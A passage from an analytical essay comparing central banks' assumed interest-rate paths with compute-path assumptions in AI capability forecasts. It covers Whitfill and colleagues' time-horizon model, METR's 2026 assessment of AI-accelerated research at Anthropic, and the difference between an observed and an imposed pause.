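| United Kingdom | 2.89 points | 2.51 points |
| United States | 2.90 points | 2.54 points |

Compared with the market rate for three years ahead, which is closer to what the Bank uses, the models did especially well in the early 1990s and around the financial crisis, and were mostly no worse at other times. Their advantage collapsed in 2021 and 2022, when rates rose without any sign of it in the neutral rate three years earlier. Models look somewhat better than markets, but a typical error of two and a half points is large for a rate that stood at 3.75% in early 2026, so replacing the market curve with a model would not make the assumed path reliable.

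Taylor's second complaint is that market prices combine the rates investors expect with risk premia, the extra return they want for bearing uncertainty about future rates. In recent years the curve has risen in the medium term, sometimes well above the 3% that Bank staff estimate is neutral. When the Bank asked investors which path they thought most likely, they gave lower rates than the curve.

Taylor thinks the premium still belongs in the forecast because it makes borrowing more expensive, whatever its cause. But it is a mistake to read the curve as a prediction. Suppose the 4% in the invented example consists of an expected rate of 3.5% and a premium of half a percentage point. A reader who makes this mistake and sees inflation of 1.75% will conclude that the bank and investors disagree about future rates, even though both expect 3.5%.

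He also argues that the curve distorted the inflation forecast itself. Rates as high as the curve implied should have pulled inflation below 2% by the second or third year, yet the Bank's published forecasts ended close to 2%. When Bank staff put these forecasts through COMPASS, their main economic model, they could reproduce them only by adding extra demand, quarter after quarter, that nothing in the outlook explained. In the invented example, a bank that publishes 2% on the market path has to add a quarter of a point of inflation from some other source.

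The demand did not appear. It could have come from a rebound in spending as rates fell, but households kept saving. Between February 2025 and February 2026 the Bank repeatedly had to revise its inflation forecasts down and its unemployment forecasts up, and Taylor partly attributes this to the assumed path.

The market curve alone could not have caused this, because the committee could have published an inflation forecast below target and let readers conclude that rates would fall. Taylor says the committee sometimes adjusted a forecast substantially when inflation strayed too far from 2%, to send the right signal about policy. His evidence counts against using the market curve, but at least as much against using one forecast both to make a decision and to hint at it. The amount of missing demand also depends on whether COMPASS correctly models how strongly interest rates affect inflation.

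### Why a committee might keep the market path

The nine members of the MPC have one vote each, and in February 2026 they split five to four over a quarter of a point. Agreeing on a three-year path would be harder still. Taylor replies that policymakers in Sweden and the United States disagree too, and that MPC members already use a market curve they disagree about. But in 2025 he wrote that a single preferred path might be neither appropriate nor feasible under the Bank's voting system. He now favours a path that staff produce with a model, which partly avoids the difficulty because members wouldn't have to vote for it.

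The market path is also public, and nobody can accuse the bank of choosing it to flatter the forecast. Liberty Street Economics, a New York Fed blog, notes that investors have a strong incentive to use all available information, including the models, because they lose money when they are wrong. It concedes that models often do as well or better. The market path also fits the rest of the forecast, because today's exchange rate and mortgage rates already reflect investors' expectations. A bank that assumes lower interest rates than investors expect would then have to decide how far these prices will move when investors find out.

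A bank can also state its intentions in words. The Bank of England said in its February 2026 *Monetary Policy Report* that the rate was "likely to be reduced further". It separately presented the central projection as a reasonable baseline for how most members saw the economy developing if neither the risk of persistent inflation nor the risk of weak demand materialised to a meaningful degree. Readers therefore had to remember two conditions besides the market path.

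### Publishing the bank's own path

New Zealand's central bank began publishing forecasts with its own interest rate path in 1997. Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, followed in 2005, and the Riksbank in February 2007. The Riksbank's reasons, which resembled Taylor's, were that market rates contain risk premia and that using them is awkward when the bank disagrees with investors. Wickman-Parak, in *The Riksbank and monetary policy*, called the bank's own forecast "much more transparent and direct". The Riksbank published a probability distribution around it from the start.

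Hampton describes how New Zealand's central bank produced its interest rate path. The model raised the rate whenever it projected inflation above the middle of the target range six to eight quarters ahead, and lowered it when projected inflation was below the middle. Staff then adjusted the result for factors the model left out, such as the fall in tourism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the Governor decided the final version. The March 2002 path rose by about 1.25 percentage points over eighteen months, which brought projected inflation back towards the middle of the 0 to 3% target range. With a constant rate, the forecast would have shown inflation rising above 3% and staying there.

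A forecast that assumes the path the bank itself expects to follow comes closest to a central forecast, but the bank's decisions can still differ from that path. Soon after the 11 September attacks, the Reserve Bank cut its rate by half a point to guard against a severe world slowdown, although it thought one fairly unlikely. The decision had to allow for a small chance of something much worse, which the published path left out because it described the most likely course of events.

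A central bank that publishes its own interest-rate path is responsible for any error in it. In February 2017, the Riksbank's *Repo rate unchanged at −0.50 per cent* forecast a repo rate of 0.49% for the first quarter of 2020. The actual rate that quarter was zero, according to FocusEconomics' *Riksbank leaves the repo rate unchanged in February*. The Riksbank had misjudged its own behaviour, though the half-point error is small compared with those in the table above, and one case is little evidence about the method.

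Central bankers worry more that people will take the path for a promise. In Hampton's experience, New Zealanders understood that it was conditional. *Quantitative forward guidance through interest rate projections* (Hofmann and Xia, 2021) found that in New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the United States, investors change their expectations when a central bank's path surprises them, but by less than the full surprise, so they seem to treat the path as information, not as a promise. Still, in May 2024, after more than 25 years of publishing paths, officials in New Zealand spent the days after a publication trying to change how people read the latest one. Croaking Cassandra (2024), a blog critical of the bank, argued that if the committee didn't know how people would interpret its numbers, the committee was at fault.

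A bank that uses its own path can also be tempted to publish what it would like people to believe. Inflation depends partly on expectations, so a bank gains if its projections can lower them. *Optimal forward guidance in monetary policy* concludes that the public can't trust such projections blindly, and reports that the Federal Reserve's forecasts of inflation and growth differ systematically from those of professional forecasters. A bank has less scope for this when it uses a market path.

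### The Federal Reserve's individual projections

The US Federal Reserve publishes its policymakers' individual projections of the policy rate instead of a single path. Each policymaker submits the rate he or she considers appropriate for the end of each of the next few years and for the longer run, and the Fed plots these rates anonymously as dots. A dot therefore shows what one person would do if the others agreed, even if that person expects to be outvoted.

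This makes disagreement visible and spares the committee from having to negotiate a path. But newspapers tend to report the median dot as the Fed's forecast, and the median may belong to a future that nobody foresees. Suppose three policymakers project the following for the end of next year:

| Policymaker | Policy rate | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 2.6% |
| B | 4% | 2.0% |
| C | 5% | 2.3% |

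The median rate is 4% and the median inflation is 2.3%. Only B expects a rate of 4%, and B thinks it would bring inflation down to 2%. The two medians are not a scenario as the first section defines it, because no single account of the economy connects them.

### The same path can give different forecasts

Choosing an interest-rate path does not fully determine a central bank's forecast. In many models, people's decisions today depend on what they expect later, and such a model can have several solutions if the interest rate follows a fixed path whatever happens. Galí's three ways of bringing about a path all avoid this problem, but they produce different forecasts, as noted in the first section.

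An economy much simpler than Galí's shows how this is possible. Lenders in it always demand a real return of 2%, so the interest rate in year t equals 2% plus the inflation that people expect for the following year:

i(t) = 2% + expected π(t+1)

Let the assumed path be 5% this year and 4% in every year after that. Inflation must then be 3% next year and 2% from the year after. But the equation leaves this year's inflation open, since this year's interest rate depends only on next year's inflation. To fill the gap, the forecaster has to specify what the bank would do if inflation turned out differently, for example

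i(t) = assumed rate(t) + 1.5 × (π(t) − a(t))

where a(t) is the inflation that the bank will accept in year t. Imagine two banks that both accept 3% next year and 2% afterwards. This year, one accepts 2% and the other 4%. If inflation exceeded the accepted figure, the bank would raise its rate above the path. By the first equation, people would then have to expect even higher inflation next year, and so on in an endless spiral. Economists usually rule such spirals out. That leaves only the solution in which inflation equals the accepted figure every year, and the last term of the rule is then always zero.

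Both banks therefore set 5% this year and 4% afterwards, as assumed. Inflation this year is 2% in one economy and 4% in the other. The difference comes entirely from what each bank would have done in situations that never occur, so nobody could infer it from the path.

The Bank of England assumed in its constant-rate forecasts that people expected rates to change and were surprised each time they didn't. It also assumed that asset prices responded to each surprise. If people had instead believed from the start that the rate would stay at 4%, the exchange rate would have moved at once and the inflation forecast would have been different, even with the same assumed rate.

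### The corresponding choices for compute

Someone forecasting AI capabilities has similar options for the path of compute: assume it keeps growing at its recent rate, take the path from companies' announced plans, or use the path the forecaster expects.

Like a constant interest rate, constant growth is an assumption that works reasonably well for a year or two and becomes less plausible the further the forecast runs. Fourfold annual growth compounds to about a thousandfold in five years and a millionfold in ten, and that growth has to be funded. The forecast may also contradict its own assumption if AI systems in its later years earn enough, or disappoint investors enough, to change how much companies spend.

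Announced plans resemble the market path in that they come from people with money at stake and a reader can check them. But they also contain something like a risk premium, because a company may announce more than it expects to build in order to impress investors or secure chips and grid connections.

A forecaster who uses such plans without believing them can also end up in the position that Taylor describes. Suppose a milestone needs a 10,000-fold gain from compute and better algorithms combined. The forecaster privately expects compute to grow fourfold a year and algorithms to contribute a factor of 2.5, for a total of tenfold a year, which puts the milestone four years away. Announced plans imply fivefold growth in compute. To keep the date at four years, the forecaster has to cut the contribution of algorithms to a factor of 2, with no other reason for the change. A reader who later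 substitutes the more realistic fourfold growth in compute gets a total of eightfold a year and a date about five months too late.

The forecaster's own expected path avoids this, and it is the natural choice for a central forecast. Using it is less risky for an outside forecaster than for a central bank. An outside forecaster doesn't decide how much compute anybody buys, so nobody will take the path for a promise or search it for hints about policy. An AI company forecasting its own progress, or a government considering a limit on compute, is closer to the central bank's position.

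Readers who disagree with the forecaster about compute can substitute their own view only if the report prints the assumed path year by year, as the Bank of England did for interest rates in 2004. They also need to know what causes the growth, because fourfold growth from cheaper chips leaves a company more money for researchers than the same growth from larger budgets.

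## From an assumed compute path to a capability date

A reader who disagrees with a forecast's compute path needs a rule for converting a different path into a different date. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) propose that if compute growth halves, growth in METR's time horizon halves too. They apply this rule to a spending projection that OpenAI made in 2025. On that path, AI systems would reach a 50% horizon of one month in 2033, rather than 2029 as the earlier trend would suggest.

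### Two equations

The first equation connects the horizon to compute:

Y = F(A · C)

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is the compute used to train a model, and A measures how good the algorithms are. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the compute, A doubles, which has the same effect as doubling C. The product A · C is therefore called effective compute. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon.

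The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

The left side is the speed of improvement. E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find as algorithms get better. Economists use an equation of this form for technological progress in general, usually with the number of researchers in place of E. Whitfill and colleagues use compute instead because it may be the main bottleneck. Their equation has no term for researchers, human or artificial, so having ten times as many would not change the predicted speed of improvement.

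### Why the horizon grows in proportion to compute

Growth is easiest to count in doublings. Compute that grows fourfold in a year doubles twice, so half that growth is one doubling, or twofold a year.

Suppose that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor, 2^γ. Mathematicians call such a function a power law. The doublings of A · C are the doublings of A plus the doublings of C, so

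growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of the algorithms:

growth of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

More experiments raise the numerator of this fraction, which makes algorithms improve faster. As algorithms improve, the denominator rises too, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E, the rate at which the numerator and denominator grow equally fast. At recent rates of compute growth, half of this adjustment takes only months.

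Finally, suppose the company always splits its research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. C and E then grow as fast as the total, and

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and take 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI, which makes the multiplier 0.454 × 1.95 ≈ 0.885. If research compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon doubles 1.77 times a year, or once every 6.8 months, which is close to the seven months of METR's original trend. METR's *Featured Research* reports generally similar rates on nine benchmarks in fields such as mathematics, robotics and self-driving. If compute grows only twofold a year, the doubling time becomes 13.6 months.

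The forecast itself doesn't need these estimates. Whitfill and colleagues divide OpenAI's past horizon growth by its past compute growth, then multiply that ratio by the compute growth they assume for the future. This works only if the ratio stays constant. They argue that it was constant from 2019 to 2025, because horizon and compute both grew at steady rates.

But other things also grew steadily in those years, including OpenAI's staff, which increased about 1.6-fold a year. Steady growth in both compute and the horizon doesn't show that one caused the other, so the claim that slower compute growth would slow the horizon's growth depends on the equations.

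### A test on two families of models

Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 are families of language models. The models within each family share the same algorithms but differ in size and training compute. Under a power law with A fixed, plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of compute should give a straight line with the same slope for both families.

Whitfill and colleagues fitted a single slope to 30 data points, letting each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level. The slope accounted for about 91% of the variation that the starting levels left unexplained (a shared-slope R² of 0.906). The points levelled off somewhat at the top, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which was too little for the largest model. To correct for this, the researchers replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute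 that could have produced an equally good model, which raised R² to 0.949.

This is a good fit over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two model families. Qwen's horizons were inferred from benchmark scores, and the researchers measured Llama's less carefully than METR usually does. Some levelling off also remained after the adjustment. A curve with diminishing returns fitted better, with an R² of 0.972, though an extra parameter nearly always improves a fit. Under that curve, the slowdown in compute delays a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

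The test also leaves the second equation untouched. Comparing models with the same algorithms can't show what makes algorithms improve.

### From OpenAI's budget to 2033

The projection of OpenAI's spending came from a September 2025 article in The Information and ran to 2030. Whitfill and colleagues converted dollars into operations by assuming that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. On the resulting path, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. They assumed that growth after 2030 would continue at the 2029–2030 rate.

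If OpenAI follows its compute projection, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the trend suggests. The paper calls the scenario "primarily illustrative" and doesn't say how likely OpenAI is to follow the projection, so these are conditional forecasts rather than central predictions.

### A worked example

As an example of the rule, suppose the 50% horizon was 16 hours at the start of April 2026 and doubles every four months, and the target is a working month of 167 hours. Reaching the target takes log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings, or about 13.5 months, which gives a date in mid-May 2027.

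Suppose compute growth halves from January 2027, so the horizon takes eight months to double. By that January, the horizon has grown for nine months at the old pace, or 2.25 doublings, and stands at 76 hours. The remaining 1.13 doublings take nine months, so the date moves to early October 2027.

The slowdown delays the milestone by four and a half months, which is how long it would have taken to reach from January at the old pace. Halving the growth rate doubles the remaining time, so the delay equals the time that was left. More distant milestones are therefore delayed by more. The delay also grows with the reliability required, because a system's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon and has further to go when the slowdown begins.

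| Horizon in April 2026 | Date for 167 hours, steady growth | Date if growth halves in January 2027 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% reliability | May 2027 | October 2027 | 4.5 months |
| 3.2 hours at 80% reliability | February 2028 | April 2029 | 14 months |

The 50% horizon can be more than five times as long as the 80% horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of almost 11. With that ratio, the delay at 80% would be 18 months.

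The 16-hour starting point is reasonable for April but uncertain. According to Understanding AI, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Two more months at the assumed pace would raise that to 17 hours. But METR's original tasks ran only to 30 hours, and when a system can do most of a test, its score depends on a few of the longest tasks. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's range was more than 20 hours, over four times the central estimate, which METR attributed to limited data.

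If the true starting point was 8 hours, the target date is September 2027 with steady growth and June 2028 with the slowdown. If it was 32 hours, the target date is January 2027 with steady growth and February 2027 with the slowdown. An error in the starting point can shift the date more than the slowdown does.

The four-month doubling time is also an assumption, though recent figures support it. Understanding AI puts the time horizon of OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, at 40 minutes. The horizon therefore grew 18-fold in the 14 months to Opus 4.6, doubling every 3.4 months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts current growth at "10x/Year" in its full title, which means a doubling every 3.6 months.

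At such a pace, the 50% horizon reaches a month before 2028, when compute growth slows on the path Whitfill and colleagues used, so the slowdown would not delay this milestone. Their 2033 date depends on the horizon still being well short of a month when the slowdown begins, which looked likely in 2025 given a doubling time of seven months.

### OpenAI's later spending projections

The headline of the article behind the forecast put OpenAI's computing costs at $350 billion, and later figures are much higher. In February 2026, a source told Reuters that OpenAI was aiming to spend about $600 billion on computing through 2030, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier spoken of a commitment to spend $1.4 trillion on 30 gigawatts of computing capacity.

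In July, Hess (2026) wrote in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* that the spending would reportedly reach US$750 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reported a figure of US$856 billion from a presentation to investors that month. The US$856 billion covers 2026 to 2030 and includes infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*.

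Does a bigger budget bring the 2033 date forward? Not necessarily, because the date depends on how fast compute grows late in the decade, and a five-year total doesn't reveal that. Here are two invented ways of spending $856 billion:

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Growth in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late spending ($ billion) | 60 | 95 | 150 | 225 | 326 | 45% |
| Early spending ($ billion) | 100 | 160 | 190 | 200 | 206 | 3% |

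If a dollar buys 40% more compute each year and the last year's growth continues, compute doubles about once a year on the first path and about every two years on the second. The time horizon would then also grow about twice as fast on the first path.

Not all of this money goes to research. OpenAI's total includes the cost of running models for customers, which rose fourfold in 2025, according to Business Standard. If serving customers takes up a growing share of the chips, research compute grows more slowly than the budget.

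An outside estimate from November is lower than OpenAI's own. 杨 (2026), in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*, reports that the research firm Bernstein added up OpenAI's disclosed contracts and got a total of $614 billion by 2030, with annual spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031. This is itself a conditional forecast, since it assumes every contract goes ahead on schedule. The estimate may peak in 2031 only because OpenAI has not yet signed contracts for later years. If spending did stop growing in 2031, research compute could grow only through better chips or a larger share of the budget.

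All the later totals are well above $350 billion, so the spending path behind the 2033 date now looks too low. Without the yearly figures, it is harder to tell whether the path also slows down too early.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Whitfill and colleagues say that their model rules out a software feedback loop, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems without needing more compute. If compute is the only limit on research, adding AI researchers helps as little as adding human ones. The model applies only while compute is roughly the only limit, and METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic is the most direct evidence on whether it still is.

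Four METR researchers worked on the assessment for 11 weeks. They saw data on training compute and the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff members. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes their conclusions at length. The headline estimate that progress roughly doubled compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and covers only well-specified tasks.

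The main public evidence that AI progress has sped up is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It sees no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident of this because it has changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times.

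#### Could more experiments explain it?

In the model, if training compute has not accelerated, only faster growth in experimental compute can explain a lasting acceleration. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and better algorithms contribute a factor of 3.5, which is Whitfill and colleagues' estimate. Effective compute then grows 14-fold a year. To double twice as often, it would have to grow 196-fold a year (14 × 14). Training compute would still contribute a factor of 4, so algorithms would have to contribute a factor of 49. That would require experimental compute to grow about 74-fold a year instead of fourfold.

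No company can buy chips at that rate for long. Moving chips from training to experiments wouldn't help much if Anthropic resembles OpenAI, where training uses only about a tenth of research compute. At the bottom of METR's range, a speed-up of 1.3, experimental compute would need to grow almost tenfold a year, which is conceivable. Tadepalli's suggestion that extra compute for experiments drove part of the acceleration therefore fits a small speed-up much better than a doubling. The calculation is rough because the confidence interval around the factor of 3.5 runs from about 2 to 37.

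A single good idea can also cause a burst of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR also thinks causes other than AI assistance probably played a large part in late 2025, though it attributes most of the present acceleration to AI.

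#### The redacted evidence

Readers can't check that attribution. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. The remaining evidence can support the claim that Anthropic's models are improving faster, but the forecast depends on why they are improving faster. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

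Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable motive, but it doesn't make the conclusion easier to verify.

Mother Jones also reports the objection that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access. One co-author received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it. METR takes no money from AI companies, and it has publicly contradicted Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". This shows some independence, though a company about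 to sell shares may not object to a finding that it is moving faster than it claimed.

The unredacted evidence from inside Anthropic is weak. In informal polls, staff with access to the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as when unassisted, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR gave these estimates little weight because staff had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

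Kwa (2026) instead started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculates that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. Kwa, a METR researcher, was giving his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.

OpenAI published a study later in November, using data that Mother Jones describes as richer than METR's. On a measure similar to the Anthropic index, OpenAI found only a small increase in the pace of progress, although many of its employees used AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. AI assistance may have helped Anthropic more than OpenAI, or Anthropic's earlier pace may have been unusually slow. METR lists the second possibility among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

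#### Would a speed-up make compute unimportant?

Even if AI speeds up research, the horizon can still depend on compute. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to their second equation, weighting labour at 0.67 and experiments at 0.33. With this change, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

AI researchers are different, because their number can grow with effective compute. Imagine that they do all the research. Let compute grow at rate g and algorithms at rate a, so that AI labour grows at g + a. Using the earlier value of 0.95 for λ/β,

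a = 0.95 × (0.33g + 0.67(g + a))

which gives a ≈ 2.6g. Effective compute then grows at 3.6g, against 1.95g in the original model. Progress is 1.85 times as fast, but if g halves, so does everything else. The rule for converting a compute slowdown into a horizon slowdown would survive, although every milestone would come sooner.

Progress could keep accelerating without more compute only if each gain in algorithms led to further gains at least as large. Here each gain leads to further gains only 0.95 × 0.67 = 0.64 times as large, so the effect dies away. But both numbers are rough estimates for a single company, and the true product could be above 1. METR's evidence doesn't show whether it is, because the pace could double in either case.

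### What the 2033 date assumes

The table lists the conditions behind the date, including one about deliberate slowdowns, which the next section takes up.

| Condition | How it looks in November 2026 | Effect on the date if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spends what it projected in 2025 | Weaker: later totals are much higher | Earlier, if growth late in the decade is also higher |
| Growth after 2030 stays at its 2029–2030 rate | Untested | Either way |
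| A dollar buys more compute each year at the 2018–2025 rate of improvement | Untested | Either way |
| Research keeps its share of compute, split in the same way between training and experiments | Uncertain: the cost of serving customers is rising fast | Later, if customers crowd out research |
| Horizon growth keeps its old ratio to compute growth | Weaker: the horizon has doubled about twice as fast since late 2024 | Earlier |
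| Returns to effective compute don't diminish | Doubtful from the start | Later |
| Compute limits algorithmic progress, with no software feedback loop | Weaker, if METR is right about Anthropic; OpenAI's study gives less reason for doubt | Earlier |
| OpenAI's compute stands in for that of the leading company | Weaker: in February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | Earlier |
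| Extra compute improves models immediately | Never strictly true | Slightly earlier, because a slowdown takes time to have an effect |
| The time horizon can be measured at a month | Doubtful: METR's original tasks stopped at 30 hours | Unclear |
| Nobody deliberately slows AI down | A matter of policy | Later |

Most of the conditions that look less likely to hold than they did in 2025 would bring the date forward if they failed. The most important is that the time horizon keeps growing in its old ratio to compute. If the horizon instead keeps doubling every four months, it will reach month-long tasks before the projected slowdown starts. Diminishing returns would delay the date, and the recent acceleration doesn't rule them out for longer tasks.

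Whitfill and colleagues also published a web app that converts any compute path, in dollars or operations, into a path for the time horizon, so readers can apply the rule without accepting the 2033 date. Entering a higher budget corrects only the first condition in the table. To give a useful date for a one-month horizon, the app would also need a newer starting point and a newer ratio of horizon growth to compute growth.

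## Forecasting under an assumed policy

The last condition behind the 2033 date was that nobody deliberately slows AI down. A forecaster can instead assume that AI development pauses and ask when a milestone would arrive. The answer depends on whether the pause happens without anyone choosing it or somebody decides to impose it.

Governments and companies are more likely to pause AI development when progress is fast, because fast progress frightens them. News of a pause is therefore evidence of rapid progress as well as a reason to expect slower progress afterwards. Someone who hears the news has to account for both, but a government deciding whether to pause needs to account only for the slowdown, because it learns nothing new about AI from its own decision.

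### A pause observed and a pause imposed

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 possible worlds, AI research moves fast in half and slowly in the other half. A pause occurs in 60% of the fast worlds and 10% of the slow ones. Without a pause, some milestone arrives by the end of 2029 in 80% of fast worlds and 20% of slow ones. A pause halves those chances.

| | Number of worlds | Milestone arrives by 2029 |
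|---|---|---|
| Fast, with a pause | 300 | 120 (40%) |
| Fast, no pause | 200 | 160 (80%) |
| Slow, with a pause | 50 | 5 (10%) |
| Slow, no pause | 450 | 90 (20%) |

The milestone arrives in 125 of the 350 worlds with a pause (36%) and in 250 of the 650 without one (38%). The difference between these rates greatly understates the effect of the pause, because 86% of the worlds with a pause are fast, compared with 31% of those without one.

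Suppose a government imposes a pause in all 1,000 worlds. The milestone arrives in 200 fast worlds and 50 slow ones, or 25% of the total. If the government instead prevents a pause in every world, the milestone arrives in 400 fast worlds and 100 slow ones, or 50%. Statisticians write P(milestone | pause) for the 36% and P(milestone | do(pause)) for the 25%, where "do" means that somebody sets the condition from outside.

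A pension fund that learns of a pause and knows nothing else should use 36%. A government deciding whether to pause should compare the 25% chance with a pause to the 50% chance without one. If it used the observed figures instead, it would wrongly conclude that a pause lowers the chance by only two or three percentage points. In the observed figures, a pause could even appear to raise the chance. If slow worlds never paused, the milestone would arrive in 40% of the worlds with a pause and 37% of those without, although each pause would still halve the chance.

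The difference disappears for anyone who already knows whether progress is fast or slow. If progress is fast, a pause cuts the chance from 80% to 40% whether it is observed or imposed. A report can therefore help both readers by giving separate forecasts for fast and slow progress.

### Three methods from economics

Central banks have the same difficulty with interest rates. They usually cut rates because the economy is weak, so low rates tend to go with low inflation, even though a cut by itself raises inflation. Economists often forecast with a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each variable from the recent values of all the variables. They attribute the equations' errors to shocks, such as a sudden fall in spending or an unexpected policy decision.

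Waggoner and Zha (1998), in *Conditional Forecasts in Dynamic Multivariate Models*, fix the future path of one variable, such as an interest rate of 5% for the next year. They call a fixed path a hard condition and a range of values a soft condition. Many combinations of shocks could produce the fixed path. Earlier economists had calculated the most likely combination, the one with the smallest sum of squared shocks, and used it to forecast the other variables. Waggoner and Zha added the probability distribution around this forecast, which accounts for other possible shocks and for errors in the estimated equations.

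Here is a small invented case with two kinds of shock, each measured in standard deviations, so that a shock of 1 is of typical size:

| Shock of size 1 | Effect on the interest rate | Effect on inflation |
|---|---|---|
| The economy weakens | −0.4 points | −0.3 points |
| The bank cuts for reasons unconnected with the economy | −0.2 points | +0.2 points |

If the assumed path puts the rate half a point below the earlier forecast, the shocks e and p must satisfy 0.4e + 0.2p = 0.5. The sum e² + p² is smallest when e = 1 and p = 0.5. Most of the half-point difference then comes from a weak economy, and inflation is 0.2 points lower than in the earlier forecast.

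Antolin-Diaz, Petrella and Rubio-Ramírez (2018), in *Structural Scenario Analysis with SVARs*, specify which shock drives the path and leave the others at their usual distribution. If only policy shocks can lower the rate, p has to be 2.5, and inflation is 0.5 points higher. The interest-rate path is the same as before, but inflation moves in the opposite direction.

They found the same reversal in American data when they assumed a policy rate of 1% for two years. Output and inflation came out below the ordinary forecast when they used the equations to infer the most likely causes of that path, and above it when they assumed that policy shocks alone produced it. Economists call an announcement of the first kind Delphic, after the oracle, because the bank is sharing what it knows about the economy. An Odyssean announcement, named after Odysseus tied to the mast, commits the bank to a rate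 whatever the economy does.

Forecasting under an imposed policy takes more assumptions than forecasting under an observed one. To identify policy shocks, Antolin-Diaz and colleagues had to assume, among other things, that an unexpected tightening immediately lowers output and inflation, and that such a shock was the largest cause of the unexpected change in interest rates at the end of 1979. Waggoner and Zha proved that forecasts conditioned only on a variable's path don't depend on how one identifies the shocks, so a reader who rejects the assumption about 1979 can still accept those forecasts.

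Antolin-Diaz and colleagues also measure how far a scenario's shocks depart from normal ones, and express this as the bias of a coin, where 0.5 is a fair coin. They take 0.99 to mean that a scenario is quite unlikely. In the invented case, if the spread of the shocks stays the same, the most likely combination of shocks scores 0.84 and the policy shock alone scores 0.99.

Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, ask how far a policy can depart from past practice before such forecasts stop working. The equations describe how people behaved when they expected the central bank to act roughly as it had before. If the bank does something very different, people may conclude that the way it sets policy has changed and alter their own behaviour. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. Leeper and Zha call an intervention modest if its direct effects stay well within two standard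 deviations of their usual variation. The policy shock of 2.5 fails that test, while a cut of 0.2 points passes easily. When an intervention fails, a forecaster can no longer assume that people will behave as they did before, although they still might.

In their theoretical model, a small change that lasts is more likely to upset the forecast than a large one that soon ends, because it gives people time to decide that policy has changed. By that standard, a company's two-week pause in training is probably modest, but a ten-year treaty on AI is not. No such treaty has existed, so there is no usual variation to compare it with. Companies might rush to finish training before it took effect, and researchers might turn to methods that it didn't cover. A forecaster can learn little about either response from trends measured while nobody expected a treaty, and so has to work them out separately.

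### Why the cause of a compute slowdown matters

Compute growth could halve because chips are scarce, because customers buy less AI than companies hoped, or because governments agree to limit it. Whitfill and colleagues' model would give the same capability forecast in all three cases, since compute is its only input. But the cause affects how much money and talent go into improving algorithms.

In a chip shortage, companies still have customers and money, so they have a strong reason to hire researchers who can get more out of each chip. When demand is weak, companies lose revenue and may have to cut researchers and experiments as well. A treaty's effect on algorithms depends on its terms, and the example below assumes a treaty that restricts both compute and research on algorithms.

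In each row, compute doubles once a year instead of twice. The rates for algorithms are invented. The other columns use Whitfill and colleagues' estimate that each doubling of effective compute produces 0.454 doublings of the time horizon.

| Cause | Doublings a year from algorithms | Time horizon doubles every | Time from a 16-hour horizon to a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
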